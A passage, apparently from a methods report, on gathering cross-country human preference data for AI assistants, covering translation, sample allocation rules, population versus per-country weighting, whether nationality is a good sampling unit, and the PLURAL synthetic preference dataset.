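A developer with 60 requests and four 150-word responses to each has 36,000 words of responses to translate. At an assumed 10 cents a word, that is $3,600 per language, or about $520,000 for Gallup's 145 languages. A second translator and a reviewer might triple the cost. A large AI company could afford that, so cost is a poor reason to collect fixed comparisons only in English. Finding qualified translators in 145 languages would be harder than paying them. In open conversations, like those in PRISM, each participant writes something new, so nobody can translate it in advance.

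Machine translation is the obvious way to cover more languages, and the Global Dialogues project already relies on it in part. In the team procedure, software could write one of the two drafts, while people would still handle the review, the decisions and the pretest. The same model shouldn't write both drafts, because they would probably share mistakes that comparing two drafts is meant to catch.

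Machine translation is likely to eliminate the easy errors, and a current model would almost certainly translate "having the army rule" correctly into Vietnamese. Choosing between "altruismo" and "solidaridad" for Peruvians depends on local usage, and models are least reliable about usage in languages with little written text, which also have the fewest professional translators. A tired reviewer may also be less suspicious of fluent machine output than of a clumsy human draft.

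Developers can test a machine translation more cleanly than they can compare two countries. They would randomly assign 600 people in one country to the machine's version of a question and another 600 to the team's version. Random assignment makes the two groups' attitudes the same on average, so any difference in their answers must come from the wording or chance. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, the test would usually detect a gap of 0.16 and almost never miss one of 0.4.

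The same design works across languages if the participants speak both. For example, half of a group of Indians who speak Hindi and English would judge the responses in Hindi, and the other half in English. A large gap between the halves' choices would show that the two versions of the question were not equivalent. The choices wouldn't show what the country prefers, because bilingual Indians have more schooling than most Indians.

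## How many people to take from each country

Once a question works in several languages, the number of people a developer should ask in each country depends on what it wants to know. If it is writing one rule for everybody, such as whether a medical chatbot may tell the family about a diagnosis before telling the patient, it needs a world average. If it can set the assistant differently in each country, it needs a figure for each country and has little use for the world average.

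With a fixed budget, the aim of an accurate world figure conflicts with the aim of accurate national figures. An accurate world figure needs most interviews to be in big countries, because most people live there. Accurate national figures need about as many interviews in a small country as in a large one, because population size hardly affects the accuracy of a random sample.

### Dividing 1,000 interviews

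In a hypothetical world of four countries, A, B, C and D have 1,400, 350, 200 and 50 million people. A developer can pay for 1,000 interviews in total and draws a simple random sample in each country. Opinion is split 50/50 in every country, which gives the widest margins of error. A country's margin is about 98 ÷ √(interviews in that country) percentage points.

An allocation rule divides the total number of interviews, n, among the countries. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017) includes most of the standard rules. Here N is a country's population, S is the standard deviation of the answers in that country, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.

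- *Equal*: n ÷ (number of countries)
- *Proportional*: n × N ÷ (sum of N over all countries)
- *Square-root*: n × √N ÷ (sum of √N)
- *Power*: n × N^q ÷ (sum of N^q)
- *Neyman*: n × N × S ÷ (sum of N × S)

The power rule gives equal allocation when q is 0, square-root allocation when q is ½ and proportional allocation when q is 1. The table also includes a mixture that averages the equal and proportional numbers.

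| | Interviews in A, B, C, D | Margin for A | Margin for D | Margin for the world | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 700, 175, 100, 25 | 3.7 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| Square-root | 484, 242, 183, 91 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 3.4 | 833 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 475, 212, 175, 138 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 3.4 | 808 |
| Power, with q = ¼ | 363, 256, 223, 158 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 659 |
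| Equal | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 471 |

The world figures assume that the developer weights each country's result by its share of the population. The calculation for equal allocation is:

Sum of (population share)² ÷ interviews: (0.7² + 0.175² + 0.1² + 0.025²) ÷ 250 = 0.002125

Margin of error: 98 × √0.002125 ≈ 4.5 points

Effective sample size: 1 ÷ 0.002125 ≈ 470

Proportional allocation gives the most precise world estimate but a very imprecise one for D, where a result of 50% could reflect a true figure anywhere from 30% to 70%. Equal allocation more than halves the effective sample size, because three-quarters of the interviews go to 30% of the people. Square-root allocation halves D's margin of error and adds only 0.3 points to the world's, which is why survey designers like such compromises. The half-and-half mixture is about as precise for the world and more precise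 for D.

A developer can also state its priorities and calculate the allocation from them. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* (Molefe and Clark) describes a method that gives each national estimate and the overall estimate a priority, then minimises the sum of their squared errors, weighted by priority. If each of the four countries has a priority of 1 and the world estimate has a priority of 10, the best allocation is about 432, 203, 187 and 178 people, with margins of error of 3.6 points for the world and 7.3 for country D.

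These optimal allocations sometimes give the smallest areas no interviews. Molefe (2022) reports that simpler designs that interview some people in every area are nearly as accurate, and that the power rule does particularly well.

Neyman allocation makes little difference for yes/no questions. Suppose 90% of people in A agree and the other countries are still evenly split. The standard deviation S is 0.3 in A and 0.5 elsewhere, so Neyman allocation moves interviews out of A, and the four countries get 583, 243, 139 and 35. The world margin of error falls from 2.3 points under proportional allocation to 2.2. A preference study also asks hundreds of questions, and each would have its own best allocation.

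The statistician Michael Bankier's original 1988 power rule also multiplies each country's share by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. This suits quantities like income but is awkward for opinions. If 10% of people in one country say yes and 90% in another country of the same size do, their coefficients are 3 and 0.33, so the first country gets nine times as many interviews. If the developer reverses the question so that yes becomes no, the second country gets nine times as many instead. Using population alone avoids this.

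Keto and Pahkinen compared eight rules for dividing a sample among 14 districts, using a register of 9,815 Finnish flats for sale. They drew 1,500 simulated samples of 112 flats for each rule. The typical error in the estimated total price of all the flats ranged only from 5.9% to 6.6% across the rules. But their largest district was only 12 times the size of the smallest, while India has more than 2,000 times as many people as Malta.

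Proportional allocation doesn't work when countries differ this much in size. In a sample of 1,000 people from a world of 8.3 billion, any country with fewer than 8.3 million people would get less than one respondent, and nearly half of the UN's 193 members are that small. The developer has to group small countries or guarantee each one a minimum. Keto and Pahkinen set a minimum in their sample of flats, giving every district one interview before dividing the rest in proportion.

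The population in these formulas is the target population, which doesn't have to be everyone in a country. If 10% of people in A and 50% of people in B use an assistant, A has 140 million users and B has 175 million, so a sample of the assistant's users should include more people from B.

### Interviews and votes

A developer makes separate decisions about how many people to interview in a country and how much weight to give that country in the result. The developer sets the number of interviews before the fieldwork and can change the weight at any time afterwards.

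Each respondent's weight is the country's population divided by the number of interviews there, which restores population shares. If every country has the same number of interviews, each respondent in country A represents 5.6 million people and each respondent in country D represents 200,000, so a respondent in A counts 28 times as much as one in D.

Now let opinions differ. Suppose 30% of people in A, 60% in B, 70% in C and 80% in D want the family to hear a diagnosis first. The same interviews give several "world" figures:

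Weighted by population: 0.7 × 30% + 0.175 × 60% + 0.1 × 70% + 0.025 × 80% = 40.5%

Plain average of the four countries: (30% + 60% + 70% + 80%) ÷ 4 = 60%

Median country: halfway between 60% and 70% = 65%

Most people in this imaginary world oppose telling the family first, but most countries favour it. The plain average and the median both describe the countries correctly, but neither is the share of the world's people who hold the view.

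A developer should consider how it will weight countries when deciding how many people to sample from each. For the plain average, equal allocation is best, with a margin of error of 3.1 points when opinion is evenly split. Proportional allocation gives a margin of 5.9 points because a quarter of the result depends on 25 people in D.

In model training, each country counts in proportion to the number of comparisons it supplies unless somebody adjusts the weights. Suppose the 250 people in each country compare a response that tells the family first with one that tells the patient first. The family-first response wins 60% of the time if the developer pools the records, but only 40.5% if the developer multiplies each record's effect on the training by the respondent's population weight. Weighting the same interviews therefore reverses which response the assistant is trained to prefer.

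Population weights also make errors in large countries matter more. If an online panel in A is 10 points off, the world figure is 7 points off, while the same error in D shifts it by a quarter of a point. India has about 18% of the world's people, so an error of 39 points there, the median error of the Facebook vaccination survey, would alone shift a world figure by about 7 points, more than twice the margin of error of a random sample of 1,000. A developer that wants a world figure should therefore do its most careful fieldwork in the largest countries, even if that leaves money for fewer interviews.

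### What published figures count

Pew Research Center reports the median of the countries' results for each group of countries, so every country in a group counts equally. The United States has about a third of the people in the 18 high-income countries but counts the same as Singapore, and India has more than 40% of the people in the middle-income countries but counts the same as Sri Lanka.

In the United States, 46% of adults think AI will widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with a median of 35% across the high-income countries. If people in the other 17 high-income countries averaged 35%, weighting by population would give about 39%. Medians for different answers may also come from different countries, so they can't be added together. For example, the high-income medians are 40% for people who are more concerned than excited and 14% for people who are more excited than concerned,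 but there may be no country with both figures.

Gallup's 2026 poll uses averages as well as medians. Cave reports that an average of 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Unless Gallup weighted these averages by population, each country counts about equally, which can give a very different result. For example, more than 90% of people in China thought AI would mostly make daily life better, compared with 36% in the United States. If we take China's figure as 90%, the plain average of the two countries is 63%, while the population-weighted average is about 80%.

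A survey that interviews the same number of people in each country can still weight its results by population. UNDP interviewed 1,002 people in Comoros and 1,030 in India, so a Comorian was more than 1,500 times as likely to take part as an Indian. If UNDP weighted its 21,214 interviews in 21 countries by population, China and India would make up about 56% of the result. The effective sample size would be about 5,700, before any losses within countries, and the margin of error would be about 1.3 points.

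When a developer can afford 1,000 interviews in every country, equal allocation serves both aims well enough. The choice of allocation matters most for preference datasets, which have had 1,000 to 4,000 participants in total.

Survey archives supply weights for counting countries equally or by population. The European Values Study's *EVS Trend File 1981-2017* (2022), which combines five rounds of the survey, includes both. Its equal-size weight, 1,000 ÷ sample size, makes every national sample count the same. Its population weight is target population ÷ (10,000 × sample size). The European Values Study tells researchers to apply the population weight whenever they analyse countries together, so that small countries don't count for too much. The European Social Survey gives the same reason for its population weight in *Weighting*.

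The AmericasBarometer, a survey of public opinion across the Americas, normally gives each country equal weight by scaling its survey to 1,500 respondents. *Weights of survey data*, a CESSDA guide for data archives, explains that researchers need population weights when they pool countries into one figure but not when they compare countries with each other.

The World Values Survey also provides both equal-size and population weights. Each respondent has a population weight of about 458,827 in the data for China (World Values Survey, 2023) and 3,485 in the data for Uruguay (World Values Survey, 2024). The German data have an equal-size weight of 0.654 and a population weight of about 54,097 (World Values Survey, 2023). The table shows how much each country would count if a researcher pooled only these three.

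| | Respondents | Share with no weights | Share with equal-size weights | Share with population weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3,036 | 55% | 33% | 94% |
| Germany | 1,528 | 27% | 33% | 6% |
| Uruguay | 1,000 | 18% | 33% | 0.2% |

With no weights, a country's influence depends on how many interviews its survey team happened to fund, which nobody would defend as a principle.

The World Values Survey weights countries by their whole population, although it interviews only adults. China's weight times its 3,036 respondents, for example, comes to 1.393 billion, the country's total population. Two countries of 100 million people would count equally even if one had 50 million adults and the other 80 million, so young countries, many of them in Africa, count for slightly more than their adults would justify. The European Social Survey avoids most of this problem by using the population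 aged 15 and over. It also divides its weights by 10,000, which the World Values Survey doesn't. Germany's weight would be about 5.4 on the European scale and 54,097 on the other, so a researcher who merged the files without rescaling would give World Values Survey countries 10,000 times too much weight relative to the European Social Survey ones.

Giving every survey equal weight can count some countries twice. The World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024) holds 102 surveys from 92 countries and territories, because ten countries, including Germany and Russia, took part in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Weighting countries equally avoids this, but the European Values Study supplied 36 of the 92. Countries in and around Europe therefore still get about two-fifths of the weight, though Europe has about 9% of the world's people.

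Population weights don't correct problems within a country's sample. Zielinski (2015) gives the example of the International Social Justice Project, a 1991 survey in which the American team weighted by household size, region, gender and age, the Polish team by household size only, and the Hungarian team by gender and employment status. Zielinski suggests calculating new weights for every country from one outside source, such as UN data. In another of his examples, the choice of weights determined whether people in big countries appeared more satisfied with life than people in small ones.

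### Equal people or equal countries

Statistics can show the effects of each weighting, but not which one to use. The democratic argument for sampling everyone an assistant affects implies giving each person equal weight, since an eviction letter matters as much to a tenant in Dhaka as to one in Valletta. Anyone who proposes a different rule has to explain why a person's opinion should count for less because her country has more people.

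Supporters of equal weight per country can answer that people live as members of a society. A country's people share laws on medical confidentiality and inheritance, and have worked out together how to live with their disagreements, so each country is a separate experiment in living. There is a precedent in the UN General Assembly, which gives each country one vote. People in the same country have also heard much the same news and gone through the same school system, so their answers aren't fully independent, even if there are 1.4 billion of them.

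Independent judgements matter if a developer hopes that averaging people's answers will give the right one, as it does when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. They matter much less if the purpose is to give people a say, because a woman who got her opinions from her school and neighbours has as much at stake as one who reached hers alone.

The most common worry about giving each person equal weight is that India and China would dominate. Together they have about 35% of the world's people. Suppose 60% of people there and 45% of people elsewhere prefer one response to another. That response wins with just over 50% overall, even though most people outside the two countries don't prefer it. People who distrust the Chinese government may also doubt that people surveyed in China can answer freely.

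Sampling in proportion to population need not let India and China dominate. Their combined 35% isn't a majority, and neither Indians nor Chinese vote as a bloc. Indians differ in language and religion, and Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement among them. Giving every country equal weight also lets some countries dominate, because the smaller half of the UN's members would have half the votes with about 3% of the world's people. The concern about censored or frightened respondents is serious, but it applies just as much to small dictatorships, and it is a reason to improve or discount the data from a particular country rather than to count Indians for less.

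Giving each country one vote doesn't protect small nations very well. If Malta's view on some question is unusual, it would lose with one vote in 193 almost as surely as with a vote proportional to its 0.007% of the world's population. An assistant that behaves differently in Malta would protect the Maltese better, as would limits on what any majority may decide.

Many political bodies compromise between treating countries equally and representing them by population. Seats in the European Parliament follow *degressive proportionality*, in which larger countries get more seats but fewer per inhabitant. The EU treaty gives every country at least 6 seats and none more than 96. Germany has 96, or about one for every 870,000 people, and Malta has 6, or about one for every 90,000. In 2011 a group of mathematicians proposed to the Parliament a simpler formula, which would give each country five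 seats plus more in proportion to its population, up to the maximum. This resembles the half-and-half mixture in the table, but it allocates seats instead of interviews.

In the four-country example, support for telling the family first is about 50% when the weights are half equal and half proportional, compared with 40.5% and 60% when only one rule is used. A compromise between the rules can therefore produce a tie even when each rule alone gives a clear result.

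In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose argued for weighting countries by the square root of their population. He considered a council in which each country sends one delegate, who casts all the country's votes the way its majority wants. One voter changes the delegate's position only if the country's other voters are tied. If each voter chose by tossing a coin, the chance of a tie would be about 0.8 ÷ √N, where N is the number of voters. Treating everyone as a voter, that is 1 in 47,000 in A and 1 in 8,800 in D. A voter in D is therefore 5.3 times (√(1,400 ÷ 50)) as likely to decide her delegate's vote. To give voters in both countries equal influence, A's delegate needs 5.3 times as many votes as D's. Weights proportional to population would give A's delegate 28 times as many.

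Penrose's argument doesn't apply to a survey average, because a country doesn't answer as a block. If 30% of its people say yes and 70% say no, both groups count in the result. Each person's influence on the average is her weight, so giving everyone equal influence means weighting countries in proportion to population. Penrose's rule would apply if a developer took the majority choice in each country and then counted countries. Even then, the rule assumes, unrealistically, that people vote like independent coin flips. In 2004, the statistician Andrew Gelman and two co-authors checked election results and found that large electorates produce close results less often than the theory predicts, which weakens the case for favouring small countries.

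Square-root *allocation*, by contrast, needs no moral argument, because a developer can interview 91 people in D to learn more about D, then weight their answers down so that they make up 2.5% of the world figure.

If the purpose is to set one rule for everyone affected, equal weight per person seems the easiest to defend. A developer can also calculate the result under both weightings and publish both. The choice of weighting matters only for questions where the results differ. The diagnosis question here is one of them, and because people in A and D plainly want different things, the developer should ask whether it needs a single world rule at all. Whether separate rules should follow national borders is another question.

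### Countries with no data

All these rules assume that every country has some respondents. According to GESIS's *Source data files*, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study together have covered 118 countries and territories since 1981, but only 92 of them in the latest round. A world figure from that round therefore depends on how the researcher handles the places it left out.

Most people leave out countries they can't survey, which amounts to assuming that the missing people would answer like the average of everyone else. Suppose C's government refuses permission for the survey. The population-weighted result from the other three countries is 33.5 ÷ 0.9, or 37.2%, when the true figure is 40.5%. If the developer assumes that C resembles its neighbour B, it gets 39.5%, which is closer only because B's answers happen to be similar to C's. Using A's figure instead would give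 36.5%.

It can also use C's answers from an earlier round. About 26 of the 118 countries and territories have only older data. Such data may be good enough for studying views on duties to parents but useless for opinions about chatbots.

Statisticians estimate results for areas with no interviews by using a model fitted to the other areas. In one of Keto and Pahkinen's allocations, the two smallest Finnish districts had no flats in the sample, and the model estimated their total prices from the sizes of the flats. The typical errors were 7% and 8%, compared with an average of 16% across all districts. But flats in those two districts cost about the national average. In Helsinki, where the average price was more than three times the national figure, the typical error was 23% even with seven flats in the sample. Countries that surveys miss are often at war, very poor or closed to outsiders,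 so they are more likely to be far from the average, as Helsinki was, than close to it.

A developer can give a range instead of guessing. In the example, C has 10% of the people. If nobody there said yes, the world figure would be 33.5%, and if everybody did, it would be 43.5%. Both are below half, so most people in this world oppose telling the family first, whatever people in C think. If the missing countries had 40% of the world's people, the range would be 40 points wide, and few questions would have a clear answer.

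## Whether the country is the right unit to sample

Setting an assistant differently in each country makes sense only if nationality is a good guide to what a person wants. Almost every project so far has drawn its sample by country, and many then used one result per country. Sampling by country hides very little, because a random sample of Indians includes Muslims, Tamil speakers and villagers in roughly the right proportions, but a single average for India doesn't show what any of these groups wants.

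### Variation between and within countries

Statisticians measure how much nationality matters by splitting the variation in people's answers into a part between countries and a part within them. For a yes/no question, let p be the share of people in a country who say yes, P the share who say yes across all the countries combined, and w the country's share of the total population of those countries. Each sum runs over all the countries.

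Between countries: sum of w × (p − P)²

Within countries: sum of w × p × (1 − p)

Between-country share: between ÷ (between + within)

If 40% of people in one country want the family to hear a grave diagnosis before the patient does, and 60% do in another country of equal population, then P, the share across both countries, is 50%.

Between countries: 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.01

Within countries: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

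Between-country share: 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 4%

Country accounts for only 4% of the variation, yet the majorities in the two countries disagree, so a developer who followed each one would write opposite rules. If the figures were 30% and 70%, country would account for 16% of the variation, and each national rule would still go against the wishes of 30% of that country's people.

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores people on acceptance of unequal power, individualism, preference for competition and unease with uncertainty. Depending on the trait, 16% to 21% of the variation in scores was between countries and the rest was within them.

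Each data point behind those figures was the average of one study's sample, such as a class of students. Averaging removes most of the differences between people in the same sample, so the between-country share for individuals is probably lower. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own figure of 4.2% for answers to his survey questions, and a re-analysis of his data that gave 1% to 7%. But some of the variation within a country isn't disagreement, because misread questions also add to it.

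Taras and colleagues argue that occupation and wealth often group people better than nationality does. Seven occupational categories accounted for about half of the variation in attitudes to unequal power. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. Other groupings they favour, such as national corruption or economic freedom, are less useful for sampling because they only group countries together. The people in the studies averaged 29 years of age and 14 years of schooling, so the results may not hold for older or less educated people.

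Some values differ more by country than others. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of surveys, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found that countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Only conformity values, which include obedience and honouring one's parents, seemed to be shared by the people of a country. *A New Way to Look at the Data* also reports that groups are much more alike than different, but that countries are less alike on personal moral issues. Country therefore probably matters more for requests about ageing parents or contraception than for most of what people ask a chatbot.

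### Ten models and 50,116 survey respondents

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, studied how close people's opinions are to those of AI models. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put its questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, asking each question 20 times in English and taking the most common answer. A person's alignment with a model on one question is:

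alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of possible answers

If the model answers 4 on a five-point scale and the person answers 2, the alignment is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The person's score for that model is the average alignment over the 45 items that all ten models answered.

Country alone accounted for 7.3% of the variation in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15% to 22% for the other eight models. Fifteen personal traits combined, including education, income, religion and occupation, accounted for about the same share or less. Country and traits together accounted for between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7). Most of the variation is therefore between people a quota system would treat as alike, and adding more quotas wouldn't capture it.

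These percentages measure how close people's answers are to a model's, which isn't the same as measuring their values. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, everybody in one country answers 1 and everybody in another answers 5. Both countries score 0.6 on alignment, so country accounts for none of the variation in alignment, even though the two publics disagree as much as the scale allows.

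The share of variation that country accounts for also depends on the questions. For most models, country accounted for much less on the 21 items that ask how much the respondent resembles an invented person, such as one who values following rules. The full set adds questions about gay rights, climate change and European integration, and Wightman and colleagues think answers to such questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. The study covers only Europe and Israel, so country might account for more in a worldwide sample.

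Differences in population makeup don't explain the gaps between countries. Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to have roughly the same mix of education, religion, age and other traits, and the gaps barely shrank. The average score in Sweden was about 0.09 higher than in Bulgaria, which on a five-point question means answers almost half a step closer to the model's. The largest gap within any single trait was 0.051, between Protestants and Muslims.

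Richer and better-educated people were closer to the models in their views. Online panels tend to have too many such people, so a developer who tested a model against a panel would probably think it closer to public opinion than it is.

### Why countries are recognisable anyway

Agarwal and colleagues, who built the PLURAL preference data from IVS answers, trained a simple classifier to predict whether a person came from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. It was right for 89.4% of 500 people, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

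Many weak differences can add up to a result like this. In the two-country example, a guess at a person's country based on one answer is right 60% of the time. With 11 unrelated questions that each have the same 40–60 split, a guess based on the majority of the person's answers is right 75% of the time. With 41 questions it is right about 90% of the time, although country still accounts for only 4% of the variation in each answer.

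An assistant usually has only one request to go on. If it guesses a user's view on the diagnosis question from her country alone, it is wrong 40% of the time, even if her answers to a long questionnaire would easily reveal where she lives. The classifier may also have learned things other than values, since a mistranslated item or a national habit of agreeing with everything would make a country easier to recognise.

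Welzel (2021), in *Nationology*, gives the strongest argument for sampling by country. He and his co-authors averaged World Values Survey answers by town and region, and found that nations accounted for most of the variation among those averages, while ethnic, linguistic and religious groups added very little. *Clustering of 316 European Regions on Measures of Values* (2013) cites similar results from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the English-speaking countries, where regions tended to group with other regions in the same country.

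Part of this result comes from averaging, which shrinks the differences between individuals. Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variation in individual answers, differences between people in the same town account for the other 90%, and towns within a country don't differ. In averages of 50 people per town, the variation within towns falls from 90 points to 90 ÷ 50, or 1.8, and country's share rises to 10 ÷ 11.8, or 85%. If differences between towns made up 5 of the 90 points, country's share would be only about 60%. Welzel's finding is therefore good evidence that towns in the same country resemble each other, but it doesn't show that people in the same town do.

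*People Are Not Just Their Countries* found that personal traits explained a lot about individuals that country did not. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, trace disagreements about how much country matters to two research traditions, one that compares societies and another that studies how culture shapes individual minds. A developer choosing a default for each country is comparing societies, but to estimate how many users will dislike that default, it also needs to know how much individuals within the country vary. They varied widely in all five Community Alignment countries.

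Countries are also practical units to sample because censuses, phone numbering and fieldwork permits are national, as is the law on what a doctor may tell a patient's family. Using any other unit requires building a sampling frame.

### Other ways to divide people

**Languages that cross borders.** To sample Hausa speakers in Nigeria and Niger, a survey firm would sample census areas in both countries and ask people which language they speak at home. A cheaper way is to pick out the speakers in existing national surveys. Suppose a language has 30 million speakers in country A (30% of the population) and 10 million in country B (50%). Surveys of 1,200 people in each country would include 360 and 600 speakers. After weighting to match each country's share of the language's speakers, those 960 people have an effective sample size of 600, which gives a margin of error of 4 points.

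The French government's compar:IA site comes closest to this in AI, but its voters are anonymous volunteers. Researchers have also split Switzerland and Canada into language regions. Taras and colleagues object that such studies often don't report how much people within each region differ, so they may differ almost as much as people across the whole country.

**Religion.** Few countries have a usable list of people by faith, so researchers normally survey a national sample and ask about religion. If Muslims are 5% of a country, a survey of 1,500 people includes about 75 of them, with a margin of error of 11 points. Pooling surveys from 20 such countries gives about 1,500 Muslims. Wightman and colleagues' results support pooling, at least in Europe, because letting the effect of each trait differ by country improved their predictions only moderately. Pew has interviewed Muslims face to face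 in dozens of countries, though not about AI responses. Global Dialogues compares its participants' religions with the world's, but recruits them online.

**City and countryside** is the easiest division, because census areas already provide the sampling frame, and Afrobarometer and many other national surveys use it. Wightman and colleagues found no clear trend from city to village in how close people were to the models, and the closest people lived on farms or in the countryside. So extra rural interviews may not add much in Europe. In poorer countries, the main reason for them is to reach people who are offline.

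**Diasporas.** A firm could randomly sample emigrants in countries whose population registers record birthplace, such as the Nordic ones. Elsewhere it would have to go door to door asking people where they were born. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has surveyed immigrants across member states, mainly about discrimination. PRISM's 75 countries are countries of birth, so a Kenyan living in London could add Kenya to the total. Her answers are a poor substitute for those of people in Kenya, since emigrants have often had more schooling and now live under different laws.

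**Peoples without a state.** Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and no single office could draw a sample of them. If a people makes up 2% of a country, a firm has to knock on about 50,000 doors to find 1,000 of them. Working only in districts where they are 40% of residents reduces that to 2,500 doors. But if half of them live elsewhere and differ from those in the districts by 10 points on some question, the result is 5 points off. The Agency for Fundamental Rights has surveyed Roma in several countries by using areas with known Roma populations. A membership register like those of some iwi would avoid the problem, but most stateless peoples don't have one, and a government that denies a minority's existence is unlikely to permit the survey.

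### More countries or more kinds of people

Suppose a developer wants one world figure and chooses countries at random. Each new country costs a fixed amount, S, for translation and a local survey firm, and each interview costs c. If r is the between-country share, the most precise design for a given budget interviews this many people per country:

n = √((S ÷ c) × (1 − r) ÷ r)

If adding a country costs $20,000, each interview costs $50 and 4% of the variance in answers is between countries, the formula gives about 98 interviews per country. If the between-country share is 16%, it gives 46. In the 4% case, a budget of $2 million covers 80 countries at 98 interviews each, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. At 1,000 interviews each, the same budget covers 28 countries, with a margin of about 3.7 points. Even a small between-country share therefore favours adding countries over adding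 interviews, if the aim is a world average. The formula treats all countries as the same size, so in practice a developer would always include India and China and apply it to the rest.

A hundred people per country are too few to show what Muslims or villagers there want, so a developer who needs to know which groups a rule would serve badly should spend more within each country. Whether to sample more countries instead depends on how well a country's answers can be predicted from the kinds of people who live there. A developer could test this by training a predictor on comparisons from every country but one, using age, schooling, religion and residence, and checking its predictions for the country left out. Large errors would justify paying for more countries. If the errors were small but people with different religions or schooling chose differently, the money should go to sampling more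 kinds of people in the countries already covered.

Community Alignment has enough data for a first attempt, though from only five countries. The closest existing evidence, the reweighting of the European Social Survey, suggests that a similar test would favour sampling more countries on moral and political questions, at least in Europe.

Countries added to a sample should differ from those already in it. *Worldwide divergence of values* reports that two combined scores account for 80.7% of the variation across nations in 40 values, so a country with scores close to Sweden's adds little to a sample that already includes Sweden. None of the five Community Alignment countries is in Africa, so an African country would be a better sixth choice than Spain.

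## Whether model-generated data can stand in for people not sampled

The best sixth country to add to a preference dataset might be in Africa, but a developer could struggle to find people there to judge responses. Prolific had too few workers in Zimbabwe for even a small test. Some researchers therefore use language models to generate the missing data. They either give a model real people's survey answers and have it write preference comparisons to match, or describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person would.

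Both methods are cheap. Interviewers for the IVS have already visited people with no phone and little schooling, whom online panels miss, and reusing those people's answers costs little more than computing time. Simulated respondents don't get tired, and they have had some success in the United States. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 predicted the effects measured in 70 national survey experiments.

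### Turning survey answers into comparisons

PLURAL, which Agarwal and colleagues released in July 2026, turns IVS answers into preference data in four steps:

1. *Choose the questions.* The researchers kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do or value. They dropped 18 groups about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, or about personal faith and habits, such as belief in God.
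2. *Choose the people.* They drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.
3. *Write the comparisons.* For each person and question group, one of three language models read the person's details and answers. It then wrote five requests the person might send an assistant, each with a response the person should prefer and one they should reject. The instructions told it to "take sides".
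4. *Expand the responses.* A second prompt turned each short response into a full answer.

In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred response advises against it and suggests reporting the danger through official channels. The respondent had presumably told the interviewer that they would never join such a strike. That answer is good evidence of what the respondent would do, but weaker evidence that they would want an assistant to argue that position for them.

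Five comparisons for each of 41 question groups make 205 per person, 20,500 for the 100 people in each country and 410,000 in all, though Agarwal and colleagues give the total as about 500,000. Running the same process on all 156,658 IVS respondents would produce about 32 million. But the 20,500 comparisons for Zimbabwe come from only 100 Zimbabweans, so an estimate for a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 55% of the country would put a parent's wishes before a career but only 47% of the 100 would, the generated data will favor the minority view, however many comparisons the models generate.

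### How PLURAL did in tests

Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 comparisons by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the respondent's survey answers. They also found some odd details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

They then trained one small Llama model each for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models against GLOBE, a separate study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies, which scores each society on nine traits such as acceptance of unequal power. Each model answered 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 mini scored the answers on the same traits from 1 to 7. The error is the average gap between the model's nine scores and the country's.

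Training on PLURAL cut this error by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other three countries in between. Without that training, telling the model the user's country cut the error by 1.4% to 6.3%. GPT-5 mini did the scoring and had also written some of the training data, so it may have favoured its own style of argument. Two stronger models gave very similar scores, but one of them came from the same family as another model that had written some of the data.

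The India model's error fell from 1.30 points to 0.94. By the same measure, the five countries differ from one another by only 0.49 points on average, so Brazil's or Japan's scores would probably have predicted India's better than the trained model did. Some of the remaining error may arise because the countries' scores come from managers' questionnaires and the model's come from its ratings of dilemmas. The five trained models differed from one another by only 0.09 points on average, about 18% of the real differences between the countries. Another training method preserved 30% of those differences.

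The 176 human evaluators compared pairs of short responses. They chose the PLURAL model's response over the untrained model's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could have been chance. They chose it over the response of a model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. The test used only the 36 of 900 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests.

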